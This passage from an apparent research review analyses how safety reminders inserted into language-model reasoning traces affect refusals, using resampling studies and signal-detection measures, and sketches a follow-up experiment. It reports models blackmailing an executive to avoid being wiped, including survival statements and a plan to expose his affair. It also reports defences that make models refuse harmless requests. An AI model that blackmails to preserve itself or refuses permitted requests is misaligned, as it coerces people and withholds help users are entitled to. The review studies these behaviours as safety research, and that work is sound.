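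Sentences about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any category, at roughly 1 to 4 rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only options were blackmail and no blackmail, with about even odds, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in the chance of blackmail. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten the executive by email, were harder to remove and had larger effects.

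Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, though they call this a null finding and not definitive evidence about what motivates the models. They note that the models' internal representations might differ from what the models write. If the same were true of reminders, a model could express concern about harm without that concern having much effect on whether it refuses.

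### A problem with the stricter measure

The stricter measure brings back some of the confounding that resampling was supposed to remove. Chance alone determines the next sentence, but whether the idea returns later also depends on how the rest of the trace develops. Traces where it never returns may therefore differ in other ways from traces where it does.

Suppose reminders have no effect, and the experimenter removes one and samples 100 continuations. Half of them turn cautious for some other reason. In this group, 40 contain a later reminder, and the refusal rate is 90% with or without one. The other 50 start helping the user. In this group, only 5 contain a later reminder, and the refusal rate is 20% with or without one.

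The refusal rate across all 100 continuations is 55%. Among the 55 continuations where no reminder returns, 18 are refusals (9 from the cautious group and 9 from the helpful one), a rate of 33%. The stricter measure would count the 22-point difference as an effect of the reminder, although by assumption the reminder had no effect.

This bias is less of a worry for the finding on survival, because the measured effect was close to zero. The bias could hide a real effect only by cancelling it almost exactly in all four models. The bias matters more for the sentences that scored highly. On the ordinary measure, all categories had similar importance, and planning sentences stood out only on the stricter one. Some of that difference may be real, and some may come from selecting traces that had already moved away from blackmail.

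The definition of "close enough" is another weak point. Macar and colleagues turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and count two sentences as similar if their lists match more closely than those of the median pair. "Could this hurt someone?" and "The policy probably forbids this" express the same kind of concern in very different words, so the method might count the first as gone when the second replaces it.

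### Handwritten doubts and resampled doubts

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences into the traces to discourage the model. They used the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, where the model reports someone's misconduct to a person who could intervene. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, questioned the plan, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences, suggested alternatives or called for a pause. Sentences such as "But is that ethical?" closely resemble safe-reminding phrases.

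Some of the sentences were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from the same model's traces in a different context. All three kinds are off-policy. For comparison, the researchers had the model generate a batch of candidate next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour, though the typical reduction was smaller. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted sentences at the five most influential points in each trace or at random ones.

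When the researchers inserted resampled statements about survival, the rate of blackmail hardly changed, just as with handwritten ones. This makes the large effects of resampled doubts more credible, since a flaw in the resampling method would probably have inflated the effect of the survival statements too.

To see what happened immediately after each insertion, they compared the 128 characters before it with the 128 after it. The table shows the results for blackmail.

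| Inserted sentence | No effect on the next lines | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones, which explains why some handwritten doubts failed. This cannot be the main reason, because handwritten doubts changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones did and still had almost no effect on the outcome. In many traces, the model must have briefly changed its plan and then returned to blackmail.

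A new plan isn't necessarily better, either. In one trace, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" after a sentence about the executive's passcode. The model reconsidered and came up with the idea of reporting his affair to the chief executive so that the company would remove him before the wipe.

The resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. In another trace, the model speculated that the executive's lover might know his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", rejected that idea, and the model then turned to writing to the board about strategic risks. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" does not make clear what the doubt is about.

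The researchers tried to improve the off-policy sentences by having an AI agent write them with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. Making a sentence more probable is evidently not enough to give it the same effect as one the model produces itself.

Handwritten and resampled sentences may also differ in where they can appear. An experimenter can insert "But is that ethical?" anywhere, but resampling can produce a similar sentence only where the model has some tendency to raise the question. If those are also the points where the model is closest to changing its decision, part of the gap between the average effects of handwritten and resampled sentences comes from where they appear.

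The pattern does not hold on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

### Why SafeRemind's handwritten phrase works

These near-zero effects seem to contradict SafeRemind, whose handwritten phrase raised the share of safe answers by up to 45.5 percentage points, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

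| | SafeRemind | Handwritten doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to prevent | Answering a harmful request | Blackmail or whistleblowing in an email scenario |
| Inserted text | About 70 words, including an order not to respond | One short sentence |
| Position | First paragraph break with entropy below 0.5 | Influential or random points in the trace |
| Sampling | Greedy decoding, one answer per request | Random sampling |

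The choice of models probably explains little. Both groups used DeepSeek and Qwen models, including some with about 32 billion parameters. Von Recum and colleagues also tested three of Kim and colleagues' models, including the 7B model with the largest gain from SafeRemind. Those models usually recovered from inserted text on mathematics problems, so they do not simply follow whatever appears in their traces.

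The difference in sampling could matter more. With greedy decoding, a small change in probabilities can turn an unsafe answer into a safe one if the two were almost equally likely, and the request then counts as a complete success. But this only happens with borderline requests, so small changes seem unlikely to explain gains of 30 or 40 points across several models and test sets.

The position of its insertions may also make SafeRemind more effective. On mathematics problems, edits near the start of a trace had larger effects than later ones, and the first low-entropy paragraph break can come early. However, the blackmail study also tested random positions, some of which must have been early.

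The content of the phrase is a stronger candidate. "I must not respond" is an instruction, whereas a model can answer yes to "But is that ethical?" Kim and colleagues also placed the full phrase at the beginning of the answer, after the trace had ended, so it could not have affected the trace. The guard labelled 99% of those answers safe, compared with 100% when the phrase always appeared in the trace and 53% without it.

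The 99% may be somewhat too high, since the guard scores everything after the trace and could have counted the inserted phrase as part of the answer. Only 71% of the answers contained a refusal keyword, compared with 96% when the phrase was always in the trace. That is still well above the 52% without any defence, so much of the phrase's effect seems to be direct.

Orders and length cannot be the whole explanation, though. "Wait, think safely" has three words and SAFEPATH's opening has five, and both reduced harmful answers without listing prohibited content. The most likely explanation is the difference in tasks. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a brief mention of safety can trigger a refusal the model has already learned. A model that finds an executive's secret in a set of emails has probably had less training on what to do. The scenario also gives it a goal to protect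 and several ways to pursue it, so if it doubts one plan, it may just move to another.

No experiment has separated these explanations by inserting the same sentences in both tasks. Kim and colleagues varied the wording on harmful requests by having the model compose a reminder for each one. These reminders are closer to spontaneous ones because the model chose the words, but it wrote them in response to a separate prompt, and they may not have fitted the trace. They raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 53% to 68%, compared with 90% for the handwritten phrase. With a newer version of the guard, the share of safe answers rose only from 73% to 77%, and the share of answers with a refusal keyword fell from 52% to 46%. Kim and colleagues found that the reminders often had an ambiguous tone, which they attribute to the model reading the harmful request as it wrote them. Spontaneous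 reminders also come from a model that has just read the request, so many of them may be just as ambiguous.

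## Whether an inserted reminder improves judgement or only adds refusals

SafeRemind's handwritten phrase is mostly a list of banned topics and a rule that includes the words "I must not respond". A model that refuses after this text may have reconsidered the request or just followed the rule.

If a reminder improves a model's judgement, the model should refuse more harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, such as a locksmith's question about picking locks. If the reminder only makes refusal more likely, the model will refuse more of both. A test that uses only harmful requests can't distinguish the two effects, because the safety score rises either way.

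### A question, a list and a rule

The rule applies to any request that "involves" a listed topic, such as violent crimes, sexual content or "overly specialized advice", whether or not an answer would do harm. A model that followed it strictly would refuse a student's question about a famous bank robbery, because it involves a violent crime, and many ordinary questions about medicine or tax, because they call for specialised advice. Kim and colleagues note that SafeRemind tends to avoid direct answers to harmless questions such as "What kind of drug is crack?"

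Their experiment with reminders written by the model itself comes closest to testing this question without the rule. They told the model to begin with a hesitation such as "Wait" or "Hmm", mention possible risks and output only its doubts. These reminders raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench by 15 percentage points, compared with 37 for the handwritten phrase, and refusal keywords became slightly less common. The doubts may have led the model to offer harmless alternatives more often, which are safe but need not contain a refusal.

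The comparison suggests that the rule accounts for much of the effect, but it isn't conclusive because the self-written reminders also differed from the handwritten phrase in tone and changed from one request to the next. Kim and colleagues did not report how the self-written reminders affected responses to harmless requests.

The table shows how the 7B DeepSeek model performed with the handwritten phrase moved to other places. The tests used harmful requests from JailbreakBench, harmless requests from XSTest and mathematics problems from MATH-500.

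| Position of the phrase | Harmful requests: safe answer | Harmful requests: refusal keyword | Harmless requests: refusal keyword | Mathematics: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 53% | 52% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86% | 77% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the trace | 100% | 96% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 99% | 71% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| SafeRemind's timing | 90% | 82% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

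The phrase made most answers safe wherever it was inserted, even after the trace had ended. An instruction can work as well at that point as anywhere else, but a question meant to start a longer reconsideration should lose much of its effect there.

When the phrase was in the answer, 9.2% of answers to mathematics problems also contained a refusal keyword, compared with none without the phrase. Mathematics problems contain nothing harmful to recognise, so if those answers were refusals, the phrase produced them without improving judgement.

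The phrase still separated harmful from harmless requests better in the reasoning trace than in the prompt. Putting it in the prompt led to about as many refusals of harmless requests as putting it in the trace (29.2% and 31.6%), but stopped far fewer harmful answers. This gives some support to the steering view, although Kim and colleagues wrote the phrase to sound like the model's own thinking. In a prompt, "I must not respond" could read as a remark by the user.

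Three controls are missing from these experiments:

- A neutral pause of similar length in the same place, such as "Wait, let me check what the user is asking for", would show how much of the effect comes from the interruption.
- The opening question without the list and the rule would show what the reminder itself contributes.
- Inserting the full phrase at random paragraph breaks, in as many traces as SafeRemind does, would show whether its timing matters. Reversing the entropy rule is only a partial substitute, because it also changes how many traces receive the phrase.

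Ghosal and colleagues found that "Wait, think again" did not make the next reasoning steps safe enough unless they added the word "safely". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tried a neutral cue, "Let's think step by step", on models with several kinds of safety training. The cue only slightly changed how often the models refused harmless requests, raising the rate in some cases and lowering it in others.

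The training made a much bigger difference in that study. Models trained on explanations of why a request was harmful, without the refusal statement itself, answered many more of the harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, and still seldom complied with truly harmful ones. This suggests that training on explanations can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones where training on stock refusals doesn't, but it doesn't show what an inserted sentence can do.

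### An apology and an instruction to reflect

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, separated an instruction from an opening phrase more cleanly than Kim and colleagues did. CARE is a defence in which a guard model checks another model's answer after every 20 new tokens. If the guard model finds something unsafe, CARE deletes the latest 40 tokens and the answering model tries again, up to five times.

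In the full version, a separate prompt tells the model to criticise what it has just written, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism replaces the deleted text, and the answer continues from there. The researchers tested each part separately with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using requests from BeaverTails. They measured quality as the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the answer to one from GPT-4o.

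| What replaces the deleted text | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary second attempt | 10.06% | 58.3% |
| The opening phrase, which the model continues | 6.09% | 55.2% |
| Self-criticism with no set opening | 5.79% | 54.7% |
| Self-criticism with the set opening | 4.53% | 56.0% |

The phrase alone and the instruction alone reduced the harmful rate by similar amounts, 3.97 and 4.27 percentage points. Together they reduced it by 5.53 points, less than the sum of 8.24, so their effects evidently overlap. This is the opposite of the "powerful synergistic effect" that Hu and colleagues describe.

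Replacing the apology with "...wait..." gave 4.44%, almost the same result as the full version, so the apology was unnecessary when the model also received the instruction. The researchers didn't test "wait" without the instruction, so their experiments, like SafeRemind's, don't include a neutral pause on its own.

The instruction in CARE tells the model that the user's request was harmful and that the answer may have been inappropriate. The guard has already made that judgement, so the model only has to accept it, whereas a reminder in a reasoning trace leaves the judgement to the model.

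The experiment also involved no reasoning traces, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model and the criticism became part of its answer. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests. The fall in quality was small, but a few extra refusals can go unnoticed in a preference score.

Starting an answer with an apology is a particularly poor test of judgement, because it can make a model refuse almost anything. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, a model without chat training, on XSTest by starting its answers with various short cues. "I'm sorry" made the model refuse both unsafe and safe requests, and the safe ones could include a question about how to stop a Python process.

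Even spacing affected how often the model gave harmful responses. It gave them to 42.4% of the unsafe requests when its answer began with "Okay" in one format, and to 0.2% when two line breaks came before the word. A fair control for a reminder therefore has to match the reminder's punctuation and layout as well as its length, at least in models this sensitive to how their answers begin.

### Separating judgement from readiness to refuse

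Signal detection theory separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily they report one of them. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those that score above a threshold. It can refuse a larger share of harmful requests by more reliably scoring them above harmless ones, or by lowering the threshold.

Write H for the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F for the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The theory measures judgement by sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and readiness to refuse by the criterion, c:

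d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model better separates harmful from harmless requests, and d′ is zero if it refuses both equally often. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 0 − (−1) = 1. After a reminder, it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, so its d′ is still 1 − 0 = 1. The model blocks more harmful requests only because its threshold for refusing has dropped. If it had refused 84% of harmful requests and still only 16% of harmless ones, its d′ would have doubled to 2.

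In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering. It was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models.

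The prompts had less influence on sensitivity (d′). Average d′ was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to answer only when evidence supported an answer, and most other differences were not statistically significant. Clearer instructions also made the models more willing to refuse without reliably improving their judgement. The three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open-weight models.

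*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also found that a safety instruction made models refuse more harmless requests. Its tests spread a harmful aim over a long text, and the model had to piece it together. Telling GPT-4.1 to consider safety raised its safety score on one of these tasks from 13% to 67%. On 100 harmless but sensitive requests, though, refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 2.3% to 13.3% in GPT-5.2.

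A reminder inside a trace should mostly change the criterion (how readily the model refuses) if it works like an instruction in a prompt. But if it makes the model reconsider the request, d′ (how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones) should rise.

### SafeRemind on XSTest

XSTest is well suited to calculating d′ because it pairs 200 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that use similar language. Kim and colleagues did not report d′, but it can be calculated from their refusal rates. In the 7B DeepSeek model, SafeRemind raised refusals of harmful requests from 33.5% to 64.5% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.4% to 19.2%.

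Without SafeRemind: d′ = z(0.335) − z(0.044) ≈ −0.43 + 1.71 = 1.28

With SafeRemind: d′ = z(0.645) − z(0.192) ≈ 0.37 + 0.87 = 1.24

The criterion fell from 1.07 to 0.25 over the same change. By this measure, SafeRemind made the model much more likely to refuse, but its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stayed about the same.

With so few requests, the margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±0.4, so a moderate improvement or decline is still possible. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a common adjustment to keep d′ finite when a rate is 0% or 100%. Applying it here hardly changes the result, giving a d′ of 1.26 without SafeRemind and 1.24 with it.

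Results at different entropy thresholds are more informative, because each threshold inserts the phrase into a different share of traces. Kim and colleagues tried eight rules, four that inserted the phrase when entropy was below a threshold and four that inserted it when entropy was above one. Refusals ranged from 54% to 89% on harmful requests from JailbreakBench and from 4.4% to 28.0% on harmless requests from XSTest. Yet d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed between 1.61 and 1.82 for all eight rules, compared with 1.76 without the phrase.

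We would expect this pattern if the phrase only moves the threshold. The harmful and harmless requests come from different test sets, which affects the level of d′, but in the same way for all eight rules. Allowing up to five reminders per trace instead of one didn't improve judgement either. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 82% to 83%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 19.2% to 24.4%.

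The setting where the phrase always appears in the trace stands out, with a d′ of 2.23. The same phrase gives 1.29 in the prompt and 1.27 in the answer, and those gaps are too large to be sampling error alone. Without any phrase, d′ is 1.76, and sampling error could explain the difference from 2.23. Placing the phrase in the trace therefore clearly leads to better judgement than placing it elsewhere, but may not lead to better judgement than leaving it out.

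A lower threshold for refusal can still be useful, because it can reduce total errors without improving judgement. On XSTest, the model without SafeRemind answered 133 harmful requests and refused 11 harmless ones, a total of 144 errors. With SafeRemind, it answered 71 harmful requests and refused 48 harmless ones, a total of 119. The total fell because the model had originally refused too few harmful requests.

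Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is. Harmful requests are rare in most ordinary use, so wrong refusals could easily outnumber the harmful answers SafeRemind prevents. But few everyday requests sound as alarming as those in XSTest. With SafeRemind's own timing, no answer to a mathematics problem contained a refusal keyword, and only 0.5% of answers to GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions did.

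### An independent test on four models

Ri and colleagues tested SafeRemind on their much larger set of requests. Their version inserts only a question, so it also provides part of the control that Kim and colleagues left out. The guards in this test classify each answer as refusal or compliance, so the share of harmful requests refused is 100% minus the harmful-compliance rate. The table gives each figure without and then with SafeRemind, and the d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

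| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 19.2% | 6.0% → 11.0% | 0.43 → 0.36 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 67.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 66.7% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 0.36 → −0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 78.7% | 44.9% → 49.2% | 0.76 → 0.82 |

Each change has a margin of error of about 0.1, so sensitivity clearly rose in Olmo-3-7B-Think and fell in Phi-4-Reasoning. The changes in the other two models are too small to interpret.

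Olmo-3-7B-Think's improvement is easy to miss because the model refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. If only its threshold for refusing had changed, it would have refused about 55% of harmful requests, given the rise in refusals of harmless ones. It refused 67.5%. With a change in threshold alone, Phi-4-Reasoning would have refused about 81% of harmful requests, but it refused only 66.7%.

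A negative d′ means that Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. A model that relied only on alarming language could easily do worse than chance on requests this hard, so the negative value doesn't mean that Phi-4-Reasoning reverses the two categories in general. These values also can't be compared directly with the 1.28 on XSTest, because the requests here are so hard.

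Ri and colleagues conclude that existing defences mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. None of the nine defences they tested lowered both error rates in the same model. That is a demanding standard, because a defence can improve a model's judgement and also lower its threshold for refusing. The model would then comply with far fewer harmful requests but refuse a few more harmless ones. Their conclusion fits Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B well, but it understates SafeRemind's benefit in Olmo-3-7B-Think and overstates it in Phi-4-Reasoning.

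Neither of the two clear changes should be credited to SafeRemind's reminder, though, because progressive self-reflection produced similar changes without adding a reminder to the trace. It asks its question about harm in a separate call, and it moved d′ to 0.47 in Olmo-3-7B-Think and to −0.09 in Phi-4-Reasoning. SAFEPATH's opening phrase moved d′ to 0.53 and −0.11 in the same two models.

The raw rates for Phi-4-Reasoning are even closer. With each of the three defences, it refused between 66.7% and 68.1% of the harmful requests and between 70.4% and 71.9% of the harmless ones. Agreement within two points is surprising for such different interventions. Any push towards caution may take this model to the same limit. Alternatively, the three test programs may share some technical feature, such as how they start or continue the trace, that changes the model's behaviour whatever text they insert.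 Running the same programs with the insertions switched off would help show which explanation is right.

SAFEPATH's phrase also raised d′ in Qwen3-8B, from 0.43 to 0.63, while the other two defences did not. With the phrase, the model refused 31.8% of the harmful requests, up from 13.1%, and 13.5% of the harmless ones, up from 6.0%. This is the best sign in these results that a few words in the trace can help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But it is one result among twelve combinations of model and defence, and the phrase is an instruction at the start of the trace to think about safety, rather than a doubt that interrupts the reasoning.

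Retraining produced equally uneven results. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis in its trace to the risk of the request. This training raised d′ from 0.43 to 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo-3-7B-Think, but lowered it to −0.22 in Phi-4-Reasoning and to −0.30 in GPT-OSS-20B. More safety reasoning can evidently go with much better or much worse judgement, depending on the model.

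### What the calculations assume

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion scores for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If one curve is wider, moving the threshold changes d′ even though the model's judgement stays the same. Results from the eight entropy rules support the assumption for the 7B DeepSeek model, because z(H) and z(F) rose by nearly equal amounts from rule to rule. No such check is available for the four models that Ri and colleagues tested. In Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, where refusals rose most, unequal widths could account for some of the change in d′.

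The calculation also considers only whether the model refused. A model that turns a dangerous request into harmless advice has judged it correctly, but its answer is counted as a failure to refuse. On XSTest, LlamaGuard3 labelled 75.0% of the answers to harmful requests as safe without SafeRemind and 96.5% with it. If every safe answer to a harmful request counts as a success, SafeRemind raises d′ from 2.38 to 2.68. This mixes two different measures, and the rise is within the margin of error, but it shows how much the conclusion about SafeRemind's effect on judgement depends on what counts as a correct response.

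### When the scorer misses a refusal

In Yang and colleagues' check, keyword matching recognised only 36% of the refusals but all the compliant answers. The guard classifier recognised 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant answers.

Errors at the guard's rate would make a model's judgement look worse than it is. Suppose a model actually refuses 70% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.37. The refusal rates measured by the guard would be about 62% and 26%, and d′ would fall to 0.95.

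The 36% figure can't apply to SafeRemind's results on XSTest. Keywords appeared in 64.5% of the answers to harmful requests, so if only 36% of refusals contained them, the model would have had to refuse well over 100% of the requests. Kim and colleagues used a broad keyword list, which probably detects more refusals, but words like "illegal" also occur in helpful answers.

The reminder probably causes more helpful answers to harmless requests to be miscounted as refusals. A reminder about crimes and privacy violations could easily lead a model to mention the law while it answers the question. With SafeRemind, 48 answers to harmless requests contained a refusal keyword. If 12 of those answers were helpful and the other counts were right, d′ would be 1.43 instead of 1.24, and SafeRemind would appear to have improved the model's judgement slightly.

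Guard classifiers have a related weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that refusal cues in a text can flip guard models' harmfulness labels, and that this problem is widespread. A harmful answer that opens with a warning might therefore pass as safe. The risk is greatest when a defence adds cautious language to the answer, as CARE does and as Kim and colleagues did when they moved their phrase into the answer. Ri and colleagues reduce the risk by averaging the votes of four guards, although a cue that misleads several of them would still affect the average.

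## An experiment that would separate the views, and how far its result would carry

Kim and colleagues inserted text into traces, Ri and colleagues tested passages that models wrote themselves, and Yang and colleagues rewrote whole traces. The groups also differed in their models, requests or scoring, so their results can conflict even if all are correct. A study that tried each kind of text at the same points in the same traces would remove most of these differences. It would need only open-weight models, a few guard classifiers and a lot of computing time.

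### Six continuations of one prefix

The study starts with about 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them in topic and wording. Many of the harmful ones should be hard. Ri and colleagues avoided the standard test sets because their models already did so well on them that there was little room to measure a change. Someone should also read the harmless requests first to check that they are harmless. Kim and colleagues left out the harmless half of JailbreakBench because some of its prompts looked harmful on closer inspection.

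The model writes one trace per request, with random sampling. The researchers cut each trace at its start and at the sentence breaks nearest to 20%, 50% and 80% of its length, which gives 4,000 prefixes per model.

Suppose a user asks how to find a former colleague's home address, and the model has noted in its reasoning that some public records list addresses. The researchers continue its reasoning from that point in six ways, called arms.

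| Arm | What comes next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Own reminder | A reminder the model wrote when resampled from this prefix | "Hmm, would she want him turning up at her door?" |
| Other sentence | Any other sentence the model wrote from this prefix | "Property records are another place to look." |
| Handwritten question | The same question in every trace | "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" |
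| Question and instruction | The same question plus an order to refuse | "Wait, is this request potentially harmful? If it is, I must not respond." |
| Neutral pause | A question of equal length that doesn't mention harm | "Wait, is this request completely clear?" |
| No reminders | Another sentence, with every later reminder replaced as well | "Property records are another place to look." |

The difference between the first two arms is the effect of a spontaneous reminder. The three handwritten arms separate the effects of the interruption, the mention of harm and the order to refuse, although the arm with the order needs to be compared with its own, longer pause. The researchers should also mark which of the other sentences are neutral questions, so they can compare reminders with those questions separately.

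The arm without reminders can show the combined effect of several reminders, which matters because influence can build up over a trace. Macar and colleagues gave a 14B DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They took 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it and copied longer and longer parts of each into prompts without the hint. The model's preference for the wrong answer usually grew gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

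The researchers should keep every trace in this arm to avoid the selection bias in Macar and colleagues' stricter measure. When the model writes a reminder, they delete that sentence, have the model write a different one from the same point, and let it continue. In some traces, the model will still write reminders after, say, 50 attempts. Those traces should stay in the arm too, even though they make the measured effect slightly too small.

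At the later cuts, the prefix may already contain reminders, which this procedure leaves in place. Only the traces cut at the start show what happens with no reminder anywhere.

### Choosing and sorting the prefixes

To find reminders with little compute, the researchers sample 200 next sentences from each prefix, ending each sample at the first full stop. They then let the model finish only the continuations they need.

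The share of reminders among those sentences will vary a lot depending on where the trace is cut. *VERS* (2026) reports that, on a task unrelated to safety, 8.8% of continuations opened with a general doubt before an ordinary paragraph, compared with 96.5% just before a paragraph that had originally begun with "Wait". If reminders behave the same way, the point just before a spontaneous reminder is a poor place to cut, because collecting 390 continuations without a reminder would take about 11,000 samples. Cutting at fixed positions avoids this problem, though reminders will be rare at many of them.

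*VERS* also made doubts more common by adding a small vector to the hidden state once. The share of doubtful openings before ordinary paragraphs rose from 8.8% to 35.1%, compared with 6.5% for a random vector of the same length. The same method could produce more reminders, but the vector might also change refusals directly, which would confound the comparison.

The main analysis should run all six arms on only those prefixes that yield at least four reminders and four other sentences. Handwritten and resampled sentences then appear in the same places, which Macar and colleagues' comparison could not guarantee. The handwritten arms can also run on the remaining prefixes, since a defence would have to work there too, but those results can't be used to compare handwritten sentences with resampled ones.

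The researchers then sort the prefixes into locked and open ones. Ri and colleagues call a prefix locked if at most 5% or at least 95% of 100 forced answers are refusals. Finished traces are a better basis for this study, because a model may give the same forced answer every time and still reach a different answer if it continues reasoning. About 60 continuations with the same outcome are enough to conclude that the opposite outcome has a probability below 5%. Sorting all 4,000 prefixes could therefore take 240,000 continuations, more computation than any other step. The main comparison should use new continuations, or the same chance variation will affect both the sorting and the result.

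Locked prefixes, which always lead to refusal, are still informative. If a prefix is locked because it nearly always leads to a reminder, the model should no longer always refuse from that prefix in the arm without reminders.

### Finished answers, forced answers and position

For each arm, the researchers measure the total effect from finished traces and the direct effect from answers forced immediately after the inserted sentence. The arm without reminders has no separate forced-answer version because there is no later text to change.

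The position of the cut matters for the dispute between Kim et al. and Ri et al. Both accounts allow for reminders that work early, but only the steering view predicts a clear effect at 50% of the trace.

Researchers can't simply compare refusal rates between positions, because the rates differ even without an intervention. *REACT* (2026) accounts for this in its position test on three DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each of three random seeds, the test edits the hidden state once at a chosen position, regenerates everything after it and compares the result with an unedited baseline for the same position and seed. The study proposed here can likewise compare each reminder with another sentence after the same prefix.

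The prefixes that are still open at 80% probably belong to more ambiguous requests than those open at the start, so a fair comparison of positions should also include one restricted to the smaller set of requests that stay open throughout.

### Labelling reminders without seeing the outcome

*HarmThoughts*, published in April 2026, is a useful example of how to label individual sentences. It applies 16 labels to 56,931 sentences. The label closest to a reminder is Risk Acknowledgement, for sentences that note a potential harm without deciding what to do, which accounts for 5.1% of the sentences. Ethical Deliberation, for sentences that weigh ethical considerations without reaching a decision, accounts for another 1.3%. Neither label exactly matches a reminder, which has to question whether something is harmful.

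*HarmThoughts* tested 12 people and chose eight annotators who scored above 60%. Two groups of four labelled 691 sentences between them. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset for $22.38. At that rate, labelling 800,000 candidate sentences would cost about $315.

In this experiment, the labeller should see only the request, the prefix and the new sentence. The original labeller saw the whole trace, and some labels depend on what comes later. For example, "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as Risk Acknowledgement before a refusal but as Performative Safety before a harmful answer. Such labels make sense for describing how harm develops, but in a causal study they would include the outcome, so reminders would appear to cause refusals by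 definition.

The machine labels also need a stricter check. *HarmThoughts* found that each label appeared about as often in the human set as in the machine set. Two labellers can use a label equally often and still disagree about which sentences deserve it, so the new study should compare human and machine labels on several hundred individual sentences. It should also count the sentences that the machine leaves unlabelled. When given examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no usable label for 34% of sentences, often because it refused to process harmful text. If the missing sentences come mainly from harmful traces, leaving them out would bias the result.

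### Scoring the answers

The guards should receive only the request and the final answer, with no sign of which arm the answer came from. The researchers can use Ri and colleagues' four-guard vote and check about 50 answers per arm by hand, in case cautious wording misleads the guards more often in one arm than another.

The experiment needs a third label for safe help, in addition to refusal and compliance. A model asked for the former colleague's address might refuse, explain how to find it, or help safely by suggesting a message through a mutual friend.

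Some traces won't finish. Kim and colleagues stopped traces at 4,096 tokens, and a reminder could easily push a long trace past such a limit. Dropping unfinished traces would remove more from one arm than another, so the researchers should report them as a separate outcome.

### How many answers the study needs

To detect a change in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% level, the number of independent answers per arm is

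n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a change from 50% to 60%, this is

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 is a sensible target.

These answers must be independent, and 390 answers to one request are not. They show precisely what a reminder does for that request and almost nothing about the next one. The uncertainty therefore has to reflect how much the effect varies between requests. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across requests, J the number of requests and m the number of answers per arm for each request, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

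SE = √[τ²/J + 0.49/(J × m)]

Suppose τ is 20 percentage points and every arm has 400 answers. The table shows the smallest average effect the study could detect with 80% power.

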